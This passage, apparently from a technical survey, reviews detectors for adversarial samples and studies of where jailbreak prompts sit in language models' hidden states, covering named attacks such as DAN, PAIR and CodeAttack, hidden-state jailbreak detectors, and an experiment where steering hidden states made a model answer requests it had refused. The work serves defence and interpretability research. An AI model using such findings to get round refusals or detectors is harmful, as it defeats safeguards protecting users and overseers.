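In *MANDA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues built such a detector for network traffic. They reasoned that an altered attack record must still work as an attack, so it should stay close to other malicious records even when the classifier labels it benign. Their detector therefore compares the classifier's label with one from a second model, which spreads known labels to nearby records so that records in the same cluster tend to share a label.

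If *p* contains the class probabilities from this manifold model and *q* those from the classifier, the conflict score is

‖*p*‖ + ‖*q*‖ − ‖*p* + *q*‖.

The score is zero when the manifold model and the classifier agree exactly. If the manifold model gives a record a 90% chance of being malicious and the classifier gives it 10%, the score is about 0.40. A second score measures how much the classifier's output varies when the detector adds random noise to the record, since the output should be unstable near the decision boundary. The full MANDA detector combines the two scores.

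Wang and colleagues tested it on denial-of-service attacks and normal traffic from NSL-KDD. They compared it with Feinman and colleagues' detector, which combines the density of training data around a sample with the network's uncertainty. Each table cell gives the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%, then at 15%.

| Detector | Fast gradient sign | Basic iterative | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
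| Conflict score alone | 94.0%, 100% | 98.4%, 100% | 98.4%, 100% |
| Instability score alone | 17.3%, 53.6% | 27.9%, 98.6% | 71.0%, 97.9% |
| MANDA, both scores | 92.9%, 99.9% | 98.0%, 100% | 95.9%, 100% |
| Feinman and colleagues | 12.6%, 96.6% | 14.8%, 96.3% | 28.1%, 97.7% |

The paper's introduction gives MANDA's detection rate under the Carlini–Wagner attack as 98.41% at 5% false alarms, but the detailed results give 95.93%. The higher figure is the conflict score's result under the basic iterative attack.

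The conflict score was clearly the more useful part of MANDA on this dataset, and adding the instability score slightly lowered the detection rate at 5% false alarms. The combination did better than the conflict score alone on CICIDS2017, a second traffic dataset with several types of attack. When set to catch 95% of the altered records there, MANDA also flagged 2.5% to 7.0% of unaltered records, compared with 3.8% to 9.4% for the conflict score alone and 42% to 65% for the older detector.

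How the detectors compare depends heavily on the choice of threshold. On NSL-KDD, the older detector looks almost useless at a 5% false-alarm rate but nearly as good as MANDA at 15%. Even 5% could be too high in practice. If 100 of 100,000 records were altered, a detector with that rate would wrongly flag about 5,000 records to catch at most 100.

These results support the prediction that a missed sample remains close to its true class, which the conflict score relies on, rather than far from all training data, as a blind-spot explanation predicts. The attack settings favoured the conflict score, because each feature the attacker could alter had to stay within 5% of its range. Wang and colleagues also exclude by definition any sample far from the malicious records and close to the benign ones, which they argue is a new benign sample rather than a successful attack.

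That definition would leave out some of the most interesting misses. In the ransomware study, the generated logs were closer to benign training logs than to malicious ones in the latent space, so a model that labels samples by position might well have given them the same label as Text-CNN did. Wang and colleagues used the traffic's input features rather than latent features, and used an encoder only in their test on handwritten digits. Their test sets paired successful attacks with unaltered samples, so the results do not show whether the conflict score can distinguish successful alterations from unsuccessful ones.

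### Latent shift and harmless noise

*Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* presents a detector for a network split between a device and a server. The attacker alters the features on their way to the server. The detector encodes the received features with a variational autoencoder and scores them by reconstruction error and by latent shift, which is the distance of the code from its expected benign position.

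The researchers tested a simple rule that flags samples whose two scores lie outside a set radius. With clean transmission, it caught 94.5% of the altered features and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the benign ones. When they added bursts of interference like those on a wireless link, it caught 95.8%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 30.1%.

Most of this noise would not have caused a miss. In a separate check on the same type of network, noise lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than 0.6 percentage points at every level except the most extreme, where it fell by 8.3 points. Noise can therefore move a sample a long way in the autoencoder's latent space without changing the classifier's answer. Distance does not measure direction, and moving a sample parallel to the decision boundary does not change its label, however far it moves.

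To reduce false alarms, the researchers added two measures of how reconstruction errors are distributed across the features. Noise bursts affect only a few features, and they expected tampering to leave a different pattern. The detector reached an AUC of up to 90%. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered sample scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one, so 50% is no better than chance. Performance approached chance at high noise levels and declined when the attacker altered features from deeper layers, where altered and benign features were more alike.

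The attack results reinforce the concern that some of the shift comes from the attacker's own variational autoencoder. Even without interpolation between codes, compressing and rebuilding the original features at the earliest layer tested in each of three networks caused misclassification in 77% to 97% of cases. Testing the detector on benign features rebuilt the same way, including any the classifier still gets right, would help separate the effect of rebuilding from that of tampering.

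### Noise vectors that fool an image detector

*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* describes an attack that adjusts noise vectors to fool an image detector. The attack succeeded from 164 of 200 random starting vectors. In a t-SNE plot, the fooling vectors were intermingled with random ones, and the researchers inferred that they do not occupy a special region. This appears to directly contradict the prediction that misses lie far from the training data.

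The plot would probably look much the same even if the successful vectors differed consistently from the random ones. Each vector has 16,384 independent, normally distributed numbers, so two random vectors are about 181 units apart, give or take about 1. Suppose the attack moved every successful vector 5 units in the same direction. Their distances from the random vectors would grow by only about 0.07, far less than the normal variation. Along that direction, however, the two groups would be five standard deviations apart, and a flat boundary between them would sort more than 99% of vectors correctly.

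In this example, each adjusted vector is 5 units from its own starting point and about 181 from every other vector. Because t-SNE is designed to keep near neighbours together, it would place each adjusted vector beside its starting point, mixing the two groups. The same would happen if the attack had moved every vector in a different direction. Separate clusters would not have been strong evidence either, since t-SNE can exaggerate gaps between groups.

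The success rate is more informative than the plot. The attack succeeded within 50 steps from 82% of the starting vectors, so the detector's weakness is not limited to a few unusual starting points. Measuring how far each vector moved, and whether the movements shared a direction, would show more.

Even exact distances in noise space could not be used to test whether misses lie far from the detector's training data, because the detector computes its own features from the finished image. A small change in the noise can alter those features far more than a large one. The real photographs in the training data also have no natural position in the generator's noise space, because they did not come from noise vectors.

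The detector in this experiment applies a linear classifier to features from CLIP, a model trained on images and text. Every image that evaded the detector must therefore have crossed a flat boundary in that feature space, even if its noise vector barely moved. To test the prediction, the researchers could compare the features of the 164 images, before and after the attack, with those of the real and generated training images.

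### Neighbourhood graphs and unfamiliar attacks

In *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* (2021), Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues trained a detector on one attack and tested it on another. The detector uses more information than a single distance. It finds an image's nearest neighbours in the classifier's last hidden layer, then the neighbours of those neighbours, and joins them into a graph. It links two neighbours based on the distance between them, using a rule it learns during training. A neural network then classifies the graph as coming from an adversarial or an unaltered image.

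The reference images include unaltered images and adversarial versions of them, so the detector can use closeness to known attacks as well as distance from normal data. Adding the adversarial images sometimes helped considerably. On CIFAR-10, it raised the AUC against projected gradient descent from 54% to 86% with a simpler graph, and from 86% to 91% with the full method.

Neighbour labels alone were much weaker. Abusnaina and colleagues adapted Papernot and McDaniel's neighbour-based method into a detector, and its AUC ranged from 51% to 70% on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack, and from 69% to 89% on ImageNet.

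The next table shows the graph method's AUC as pairs of figures. The first figure is for a detector trained on the attack used in the test, and the second is for one trained only on Carlini–Wagner examples. AutoAttack combines several strong attacks, Square makes random changes to square patches, and the boundary attack uses only the classifier's predictions.

| Attack in the test | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | STL-10 |
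|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 99.9% → 98.5% | 99.5% → 96.9% | 99.4% → 88.1% |
| Projected gradient descent | 91.4% → 63.1% | 98.4% → 89.6% | 99.4% → 69.2% |
| AutoAttack | 84.0% → 58.5% | not tested | 99.4% → 68.5% |
| Square | 98.8% → 94.7% | not tested | 82.2% → 90.3% |
| Boundary | 100.0% → 99.9% | 100% → 99.9% | 100% → 100% |

The detector transferred well to some attacks and badly to others. The study reports AUC instead of detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate, which makes it hard to judge how much performance dropped. If the scores of altered and unaltered images followed normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUC of 91.4% would catch about 61% of altered images at a 5% false-alarm rate, and one with an AUC of 63.1% would catch about 12%.

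The losses may arise because different attacks leave images in different positions. Pócoš and colleagues found that attacks designed to make the smallest change often left an image among neighbours of its correct class, while an attack that did the most damage within a limit moved it among neighbours of the wrong class. A detector trained on the first kind could learn to flag mixed neighbourhoods and then miss an image whose neighbours all belong to the wrongly predicted class. Detectors that rely on latent distance can also fail against an adversary who accounts for it.

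A correlation between distance and misses therefore depends partly on the attack that produced the samples, and may not hold for another attack. But on STL-10, the detector trained on Carlini–Wagner examples recognised Square attacks better than the one trained on Square attacks.

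## Observations of jailbreak prompts inside language models

The classifiers in the earlier experiments choose from a fixed list of classes, while a language model produces text. But a language model trained to refuse harmful requests also sorts its inputs into two groups, those it answers and those it refuses. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to answer a harmful request, so it is an evasive sample that the model treats as harmless.

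A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a feature vector, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. These hidden states make up the latent space. A prompt's position in that space depends on which layer and token the researcher picks. Many researchers pick the prompt's last token because its state at the final layer determines how the response begins.

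The analogy between jailbreaks and classifier evasion is imperfect. Language models have no output layer that labels a prompt "refuse" or "answer", so researchers have to infer the label from the response. They also can't easily measure a jailbreak's distance from the training data, which is enormous and mostly has no labels for harm. Instead, they compare jailbreaks with a few hundred or a few thousand collected prompts, both benign and harmful. A jailbreak far from all of these prompts could still resemble something in the training data, so these comparisons can't establish that it lies in a region the training data doesn't cover.

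### Three conflicting maps

In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) find that jailbreaks occupy a separate region of latent space in vision-language models, which accept an image along with text. In their main analysis, the text of every harmful request states its purpose openly, and a request counts as a jailbreak if the model answers it when an image is attached. The data consist of 3,000 benign inputs and 7,290 harmful ones.

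The team used PCA to plot last-token states from layer 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first component separated benign inputs from harmful ones, and the second separated the harmful requests that the model refused from those it answered. Linear probes trained to tell the three groups apart had near-perfect F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, in the middle and deep layers. Two other models, one with 19 billion parameters, gave similar results.

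The probes are better evidence than the team's distance measurements. Those measurements show that answered requests lie closer than other inputs to the mean of the answered requests, but some of that closeness is automatic because the same requests helped define the mean. The probe scores could also be somewhat inflated. Each harmful text appears with several images, so if versions of one text fell into both the training and test sets, a probe could partly rely on recognising the text.

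In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) used PCA to plot hidden states from layers 5, 10 and 15 of Llama-2-7B-chat, with 150 prompts in each of four categories. Successful jailbreaks lay between the harmless and harmful requests at layer 5 and had moved into the harmful region by layer 15.

The paper gives no separability score and describes the plot inconsistently. According to the caption, the successful jailbreaks lie fully inside the harmful region at layer 15, but the accompanying text describes some points from the same group as failed attempts that stayed near the harmless prompts. The source of the 150 successes is also unclear, since the paper's two attack experiments produced only 46 in total (4 in 30 attempts and 42 in 500).

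The third map, from *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), plots prompts from seven attack families in Llama-3.1-8B alongside four benign sets, using three PCA components. One of the benign sets is XSTest, a collection of safe requests that sound dangerous. The attack families occupy different regions and partly overlap with benign prompts, including those from XSTest. The map shows no single separate region for jailbreaks and no steady movement. Dang and colleagues caution that the plots alone do not establish whether the full space contains a shared safety direction.

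### Why the maps differ

| | Wei and colleagues | Wagle and colleagues | Dang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model plotted | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Jailbreak group | Openly harmful requests that the model answered | Prompts labelled as successful attacks | Prompts from seven attack families |
| Benign group | 3,000 ordinary image questions and instructions | 150 harmless requests | Four sets, including XSTest |
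| Projection | PCA, two components | PCA, two components | PCA, three components |
| Position of jailbreaks | Separate from benign and refused inputs | Between the groups, then among harmful requests | Scattered, partly among benign prompts |

The type of projection cannot explain the conflict, since all three teams used PCA. But the gaps that Wei and colleagues saw deserve more weight than the overlap that Dang and colleagues saw. PCA never lengthens distances, so the gaps also exist in the full space, while the overlap may not. With seven kinds of attack in one plot, differences in language and format may also account for all three components, so that none reflects harmfulness.

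The first two maps can be reconciled. Suppose one axis measures harmfulness and another measures whether the model will answer. Benign prompts are at (0, 0), refused harmful requests at (4, 0) and jailbreaks at (4, 3). The jailbreaks are 3 units from the refused requests and 5 from the benign prompts, so they have their own region but still lie on the harmful side, where Wagle and colleagues found them at layer 15. A plot of only the first axis would put them on top of the refused requests.

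The choice of model is unlikely to explain the remaining difference between these two maps, because LLaVA-1.5-7B builds on a language model derived from Llama 2 and the two networks are closely related. Layer depth probably matters more. The groups in Wagle and colleagues' plots became more distinct from layer 5 to layer 15, and Wei and colleagues' probes did best in the middle and deep layers. Samples in the early layers of image classifiers also commonly have neighbours from a mix of classes.

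The mix of attacks is the best candidate explanation for the third map. *HARC* (2026) measures prompts along two directions in the hidden states, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. It does this for three known attacks, DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack, first at the prompt tokens and then at the response tokens.

| Attack | Harmfulness in the prompt | Refusal in the prompt | Both signals in the response |
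|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Intact | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Negative | Active | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

At the prompt's tokens, CodeAttack lies close to benign prompts, while DAN is still represented as harmful. A study of one attack could therefore find jailbreaks near benign prompts or on the harmful side, depending on the attack, and a study of all three would find them scattered. The result also depends on which token is examined, because CodeAttack moves away from benign inputs once the response begins.

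Dang and colleagues also group prompts by attack family, whereas Wei and colleagues group them by outcome. Without a defence, Llama-3.1-8B resisted 0% to 61% of prompts, depending on the family, with an average of 38%. Unless the plots include only successful prompts, each family's cloud of points mixes jailbreaks with failed attempts.

Their benign sets also make overlap more likely. XSTest prompts are worded like harmful requests, so a model may well place them near harmful ones. Wei and colleagues' benign inputs are ordinary questions and instructions about images, and come from a different source than the harmful inputs, so a probe could separate the two partly by topic or image style.

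The studies differ in several respects at once, so no single cause stands out. A direct test would run the same attacks through one model and record the hidden states at every layer and at several fixed tokens. It would label each prompt by attack and outcome, include benign prompts that sound dangerous, and measure distances in the full space. Any probe would need to be tested on held-out prompts. The 600 points in each of Wagle and colleagues' plots, for instance, come from a 4,096-dimensional space, where a flat boundary can almost always separate so few points perfectly, however they are labelled.

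### Two explanations of a failed refusal

A model may answer a harmful request because it does not represent the request as harmful, or it may represent the request as harmful and comply anyway. As in the iCub study, fixing the first failure requires better features, while a defender could address the second without retraining the model.

The two explanations are separate only if harmfulness and refusal are separate signals. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) argues that they are, and scores jailbreak prompts on both. Several attacks lowered the refusal score, but in some cases the harmfulness score stayed high. Some persuasion prompts had a negative harmfulness score, meaning the model represented them as harmless. Each explanation is therefore correct for some jailbreaks.

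The harmfulness and refusal signals also tend to appear at different tokens. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) cites earlier work that distinguishes harmfulness at the instruction's tokens from refusal at the tokens that follow. A study that uses only the last token may mostly measure whether the model is about to refuse.

Wei and colleagues' finding that refused and answered requests separate in the deep layers is to be expected. A refusal and an answer usually begin with different words, and the last token's state in those layers largely determines the first word of the response. Similarly, a misclassified image must lie on the wrong side of a network's final boundary. The separation of answered harmful requests from benign inputs is more informative, because the model answers both.

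Wei and colleagues take that separation as evidence that the model recognised the harm but failed to refuse. An earlier hypothesis held that adding an image stops the model from recognising harm at all. The evidence for that hypothesis came mainly from requests in which the text was harmless and only the image conveyed the harmful purpose. Wei and colleagues object that such tests change the wording as well as adding an image, and that images convey some harms, such as fraud, poorly.

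Their data has the opposite weakness. Openly harmful text is the easiest kind to recognise, so their result may not extend to disguised requests. Each hypothesis could be right about the inputs its supporters studied.

Wei and colleagues also found safety warnings in a substantial fraction of the harmful answers. A model that gives such a warning has presumably detected the harm. But they identified warnings with a list of phrases that includes "please note that" and "it is important to note", which are common in ordinary answers. A warning late in an answer could also be caused by the text the model had already generated.

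Wagle and colleagues write that attacks steer the model from safe to unsafe regions, a movement that fits the second explanation better than their wording suggests. The "unsafe" region is where the model places openly harmful requests, and Llama-2-7B-chat refuses most of those. If the model had misclassified a jailbreak as harmless, the prompt should have moved towards the harmless group. Movement towards the harmful group looks more like growing recognition of harm, although the inconsistencies in the plot make this tentative.

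Wagle and colleagues also counted features that were active for a benign prompt and much weaker for an attack prompt paired with it. This count, which they call safety suppression, had no significant correlation with attack success across 30 pairs (*r* = −0.127, *p* = 0.503). They infer that jailbreaks work around safety mechanisms instead of switching them off. The result is not relevant here, because the suppressed features may have nothing to do with safety. Features that weaken between a request for a cake recipe and an attack, for example, may simply concern cakes. Wagle and colleagues suggest this for one such pair, where the suppressed features seemed to be involved in generating recipes.

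*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) provides clearer evidence for the second explanation, from diffusion language models. These models start with a response made entirely of blanks and fill it in over several steps. A classifier scores the hidden states of the still-blank response for harm, from 0 to 1. Harmful requests that the model then answered had a median score of 0.9984, while benign requests that it then refused had a median of 0.0079.

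A classifier that only detected upcoming refusals would have produced the reverse pattern. However, a tenth of the benign refusals scored above 0.9171, so *Beyond the Prompt* concludes that information about refusal also contributes in some cases.

Different explanations fit different attacks in *HARC*. The model recognizes DAN prompts as harmful but does not refuse them, while it appears not to recognize CodeAttack prompts as harmful. PAIR fits neither description well, because the model represents the prompt as harmless, shows an active refusal signal and still complies. *HARC* proposes that all three attacks commit the model to complying before it can produce a refusal. Under DAN and PAIR, the model shows strong harmfulness and refusal signals once the response is under way, but by then its own harmful text may be producing them.

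### Changing the hidden state

A model may not use everything that a probe can find in its hidden states. As with image classifiers, researchers can test for causation by intervening. In a language model, they can move the hidden state along a chosen direction.

Wei and colleagues did this with the direction that separates refused from answered requests. Let *h* be the last-token state with the image and *h*₀ the state for the text alone. The unit vector *d* points from the mean state of refused requests to the mean state of answered ones. The distance that the image moves the sample along *d* is

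*s* = (*h* − *h*₀)·*d*.

Dividing *s* by the length of *h* − *h*₀ gives the cosine of the angle between *d* and the shift caused by the image. This cosine tended to be above 0.3 for answered harmful requests and below 0.1 for benign inputs. At a cosine of 0.3, only 9% of the shift's squared length lies along *d*. That is still far more than expected by chance, since the cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016.

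Wei and colleagues computed the direction *d* separately from nine subsets of their harmful data and got similar directions each time, with a cosine above 0.7 between every pair. Position along *d* also distinguished answered from refused requests in five datasets, with an AUC above 0.85 in the middle and deep layers.

Their defence replaces *h* with *h* − *sd* whenever the cosine exceeds 0.2. Because *d* has length 1, the new position along it is

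(*h* − *sd*)·*d* = *h*·*d* − *s* = *h*₀·*d*.

The defence moves the sample to where the text alone would have put it. The rest of the image's effect remains, so the model can still use the picture. On one set of openly harmful requests, the defence lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of harmful answers from 84.9% to 12.4%, and had almost no effect on three tests of ordinary ability. Moving refused requests in the opposite direction, towards the answered ones, made the model answer 67.7% to 80.1% of them.

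These experiments are good evidence that position along *d* affects refusal. They are weaker evidence about whether the model recognizes harm, because *d* separates two groups of harmful requests rather than harmful requests from benign ones. To show that the model relies on its representation of harm, researchers would have to change that representation and see whether refusals change with it.

The defence also reduced harmful answers to requests whose harmful purpose appeared only in the image, from 67.0% to 35.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 67.7% to 3.6% for the 19-billion-parameter model. If the models were now refusing, they must have had some information about the harm. But the scoring counts every harmless response as a refusal, including a vague reply from a model that had not detected the harm.

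Wagle and colleagues tried a narrower intervention, switching off the three features that each of their four successful attacks had activated most strongly. None of the four responses became a refusal. An attack's effect may be spread over many features, so that removing three changes little, whereas a shift along *d* changes all of them together. Strong activation is also a poor guide to which features cause the response.

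### Detectors built on hidden states

A detector can show whether jailbreak and benign prompts differ consistently enough to classify new inputs. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) looked for such differences in eight models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters. Seven are transformers from the GPT-J, LLaMA and Mistral families, and the eighth, Mamba, has a different architecture. Kadali and Papalexakis arranged the models' hidden states in a three-way array of prompts, tokens and features, and broke it down into a small number of recurring patterns. They then scored each prompt on how strongly it shows each pattern, and used a simple classifier to detect jailbreaks from these scores.

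A t-SNE plot for one model shows clearly separate clusters of benign and jailbreak prompts, and Kadali and Papalexakis report similar plots for the others. The size of the gap means little, since t-SNE can exaggerate it. Three of these models are base models that were never trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful ones, so a jailbreak has no refusal to overcome. If jailbreak prompts stand out there too, the detector may be responding to their unusual form or subject, which would not explain why a refusal fails.

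Kadali and Papalexakis do not take high separability at a layer as evidence that the layer causes the jailbreak. They tested skipping the layers that showed the strongest signs of an attack in a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose safety mechanisms had been removed. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of benign prompts. Since this model had lost its trained refusals, skipping layers may have worked by disrupting its handling of unusual prompts.

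*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) uses nearest neighbours, much as Papernot and McDaniel did for images. Its detector takes the last token's state at each layer and finds the most similar states in a reference set of about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious inputs. It averages the share of malicious neighbours over a range of layers and flags the input if the average passes a threshold. The malicious inputs include prompt injections, which try to override an application's instructions, as well as jailbreaks. The test set held about 1,000 benign and 1,550 malicious inputs.

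The *SALLIE* detector had an F1 of 0.87 with every setting tuned for the Phi-3.5 model. A detector that flagged everything would score 0.76 on this test set, because most of the inputs are malicious. *SALLIE* did much better than that comparison suggests, since it wrongly flagged only 0.5% of benign text inputs. If false alarms were equally rare for images, an F1 of 0.87 would mean it caught about 77% of the malicious inputs. When Azov and colleagues calibrated *SALLIE* and a rival nearest-neighbour method in the same way, the rival had a higher F1 on Phi-3.5, but *SALLIE* had higher balanced accuracy, which gives benign and malicious inputs equal weight.

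The settings transferred only partly to another model. Azov and colleagues chose the number of neighbours and the range of layers using other models, then applied them to Gemma-4-E2B, where F1 was 0.62 for text and 0.68 for images. Recalibrating the threshold alone raised these to 0.79 and 0.98. For a smaller model, SmolVLM2, no setting they tried for the shared configuration met their limit on false alarms. The near-perfect image scores may also be partly due to the test data, in which many of the malicious images show written text and the benign ones come from visual-question datasets.

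Dang and colleagues' defence monitors attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes a new one. The defence measures how widely the model spreads its attention while writing a response and compares this with a baseline from the prompt. While the difference persists, the defence dampens or reverses one layer's contribution to the hidden state. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the share of attacks the model resisted from 38% to 97% and lowered wrongful refusals from 5.6% to 1.4%. Without the baseline, the model refused 78% of benign requests, so the raw spread of attention is a poor sign of an attack.

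Dang and colleagues also report AUC values close to 100% for distinguishing openly harmful requests from school mathematics problems by the spread of attention at the best layers of nine models. A measure that only recognised mathematics could do equally well, and the result does not concern where jailbreaks lie.

*SALLIE* gives the same label to jailbreaks that work and jailbreaks the model would refuse, so it does not predict misses. The study by Wei and colleagues comes closest of these to predicting which harmful requests the model will answer, because it compares answered requests with refused ones.

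### Guard models and model size

Developers often pair a chat model with a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. A guard model would suit latent-space analysis better than a chat model because it outputs an explicit label and its developers have labelled training data from which to measure distances. Researchers could check whether the jailbreaks it misses lie among safe prompts or far from all its training data.

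Wei and colleagues used two guard models, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B and Llama-Guard-4-12B, only as judges. The guard models and a list of refusal phrases decided by majority vote which responses counted as harmful. A judging error can therefore put an answered request in the refused group. To compute *d*, the team kept only the responses on which all three judges agreed, which reduces such errors but may also make the two groups look more distinct.

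The models used for these maps and detectors are small by current standards. The three maps come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues tested models with up to 19 billion and list larger ones as an open question. Their method also requires access to hidden states, which companies do not provide when they offer a model only through an online interface.

Dang and colleagues tested their defence on models with up to 32 billion parameters, and its benefit did not steadily increase or decrease with model size. In Qwen3 models, the defence raised the share of attacks resisted from 45% to 87% at 1.7 billion parameters, from 67% to 68% at 8 billion, and from 80% to 85% at 32 billion.

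## When a latent-space picture counts as an explanation

Some of what appears in a latent-space picture of missed samples follows automatically from the miss, and a researcher has to distinguish that part from anything new. The same problem arises with language models, because the harmful requests a model refuses are bound to separate in the last layers from those it answers.

### The circularity argument

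Suppose a classifier's output layer gives a sample the score *w*·*z* + *b* and labels it benign when the score is negative, where *z* is the feature vector from the penultimate layer, *w* holds the output weights and *b* is a constant. Every malicious sample the classifier misses has a negative score and therefore lies on the benign side of the boundary by definition, so saying that it lies there only restates the error. Its distance past the boundary, |*w*·*z* + *b*|/‖*w*‖, is only the score on another scale.

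Some classifiers choose the class with the nearest mean. For them, saying that a sample is closer to the benign mean restates the decision and can't explain it. This rule is closely related to a linear classifier's, since comparing squared distances to two means reduces to a linear score.

Neural networks often approach the nearest-mean rule after long training. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied three network designs on seven datasets, continuing to train after the networks had stopped making errors on the training data. They found a pattern they call neural collapse, in which the features of each class gathered around the class mean, the output weights lined up with the class means, and the decisions converged on the nearest-mean rule. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*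 (2026) uses the output weights as a practical substitute for the arrangement of class means.

As the classes shrink to points, their total variances vanish, so comparing a sample's mean squared distances to the two classes becomes the same as comparing its distances to the two class means. In a fully collapsed network, the fact that missed samples are closer to the benign class shows only that the network missed them.

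The argument is weaker when the network has not collapsed. Suppose the benign mean is (0, 0), the malicious mean is (4, 0), and the score is *z*₁ − 0.5*z*₂ − 2. The network labels both means correctly. A malicious sample at (3, 3) scores −0.5, so the network misses it, even though it is 3.2 units from the malicious mean and 4.2 from the benign one. In such a network, a miss doesn't determine which class the sample is closer to, so reporting the closer class adds information.

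*On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines a measure of how often the class with the nearest mean is also the class the network predicts. This measure shows how far the circularity extends. If the two match for close to 100% of the evasive samples, comparing those samples' distances to the class means adds almost nothing to the predicted labels.

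A sample's position on the wrong side of the decision boundary can still be informative. Su and colleagues changed images by up to 8/255 per pixel to make classifiers assign each one to a chosen class. The images' features then pointed in almost the same direction as that class's mean. The assigned label did not guarantee this, because ten class means vary in at most nine dimensions, and once the output weights have lined up with them, a sample can move in any other dimension without changing its scores. However, angles ignore the length of a feature vector, so a small angle doesn't show that a sample is close to the training data.

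### When raw distances point the other way

A latent-space finding also adds information when it disagrees with distances in the raw input. The classifier's label determines which side of the boundary a missed sample is on in the penultimate layer, but not which class it is closer to in the raw data. If a sample is closer to the malicious class in the raw data but closer to the benign class in the latent space, as the generated ransomware logs were, the feature extractor (all the layers before the output layer) has reversed the comparison, and the output layer only applied its boundary to the resulting features. This narrows down where the error arose, which the label alone cannot do.

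But a reversal is not necessarily a fault. A feature extractor is useful because it replaces raw distances with better ones, so it also reverses the comparison for some samples that the classifier gets right. For example, two photographs of the same object in different light can differ more, pixel by pixel, than photographs of two different objects. If 30% of correctly classified benign samples were closer to the malicious class in the raw data, a reversal would be a weak sign of a fault. A reversal also doesn't show that the extractor erased the difference between the classes, since another classifier may still be able to separate them using the same features.

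Comparing early and late layers of one network avoids relying on raw distances. Su and colleagues built a nearest-mean classifier from the features at each layer. In ordinarily trained networks, the classifiers built from early layers had significant accuracy on adversarial images that fooled the full network, but those built from later layers did not. The failure therefore becomes visible in the later layers, although the error can begin earlier and grow before it changes the nearest class mean.

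### Checks that add information

| Check | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Distances of held-out real data | That the evasive samples' distances are ordinary for new data |
| Evasive samples that the classifier caught | That the position marks altered samples in general, missed or not |
| A second encoder trained without the classifier's labels | That the pattern exists only in the features that produced the error |
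| A different layer | That the sample resembled the wrong class from the start |
| A new classifier whose failure the researcher predicts in advance | That the explanation fits only misses already known |

CADE (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a system for detecting unfamiliar malware, shows why held-out data matters. For each class, it computes the median distance of the training samples from the class mean, and the typical deviation from that median. It flags a new sample if its distance from every class mean differs from that class's median by more than 3.5 times the typical deviation. In one test, the training set contained few early examples of two malware families, and CADE flagged many later members of those families. An evasive sample at a similar distance would be no more unusual than these ordinary samples.

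Comparing missed samples with caught ones can also be circular, because caught samples lie on the malicious side of the classifier's penultimate layer by definition. The comparison has to use a measure that the label doesn't fix, such as the distance to the nearest training sample of any class. If caught and missed samples have the same range of distances, that distance doesn't explain why one group evaded detection.

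Using a *second encoder* involves a trade-off between independence and relevance. The DNN-GP encoder of Wang and colleagues uses neither the classifier nor its labels. CADE's encoder doesn't use the classifier either, but it learns from the same class labels, so it may share some of the classifier's weaknesses. The labels do help it recognise unfamiliar samples. In tests on Android malware families missing from the training data, CADE averaged an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for an ordinary autoencoder with the same number of layers.

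*DREAM* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2024) argues that an independent encoder can neglect the patterns the classifier relies on. Its detector rebuilds each sample from its latent code and compares the classifier's predictions for the original and the rebuilt version. The same comparison could test whether an independent encoder is relevant to a miss. If the classifier misses the original but catches the rebuilt version, the encoder has probably discarded whatever caused the miss, so the sample's position in that latent space is a poor explanation.

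A new classifier is useful when two explanations predict different results for it. For example, two RBF SVMs with biases of opposite sign should disagree about missed samples that lie far from all training data, but both should miss samples that lie among benign data. Recording these predictions before running the classifiers prevents the researcher from choosing a convenient explanation afterwards.

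### Changing the suspected features

Even after these checks, a sample's position is only associated with the miss. Missed samples may share several unusual features, and a plot does not show which of them caused the misses. A stronger test is to change the suspected features, leave the others alone, and see whether the sample's position and predicted label change.

If changing certain features of a missed sample changes both its latent-space position and the label the classifier assigns, those features help explain the position and the miss. If only the position changes, they explain where the sample lies but not why the classifier missed it. If only the label changes, the distance measure does not capture what the classifier uses. Changing an equal number of other features provides a control.

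CADE (Contrastive Autoencoder for Drifting detection and Explanation) uses this kind of intervention to explain latent distances. Drifting samples are those that have moved away from the training data. Yang and colleagues tested CADE on Android apps described by 1,340 features, such as the permissions an app requests, and on network traffic records. In each experiment, they left one malware family or type of attack out of the training data and treated its samples as drifting.

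The encoder reduces each app to seven numbers. For two training samples a distance *d* apart in the latent space, training adds a penalty of *d*² if they belong to the same class and

max(0, *m* − *d*)²

if they belong to different classes, where *m* is a fixed margin. Samples of one class therefore move together, and different classes move apart until they are at least *m* from each other. A reconstruction term keeps the code informative about the original input.

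To explain a drifting sample *x*, CADE finds the nearest class mean *c* and the training sample *r* that lies closest to it. It then searches for a small set of features to copy from *r* into *x*, minimising

‖*E*(*x*′) − *c*‖ + λ*R*,

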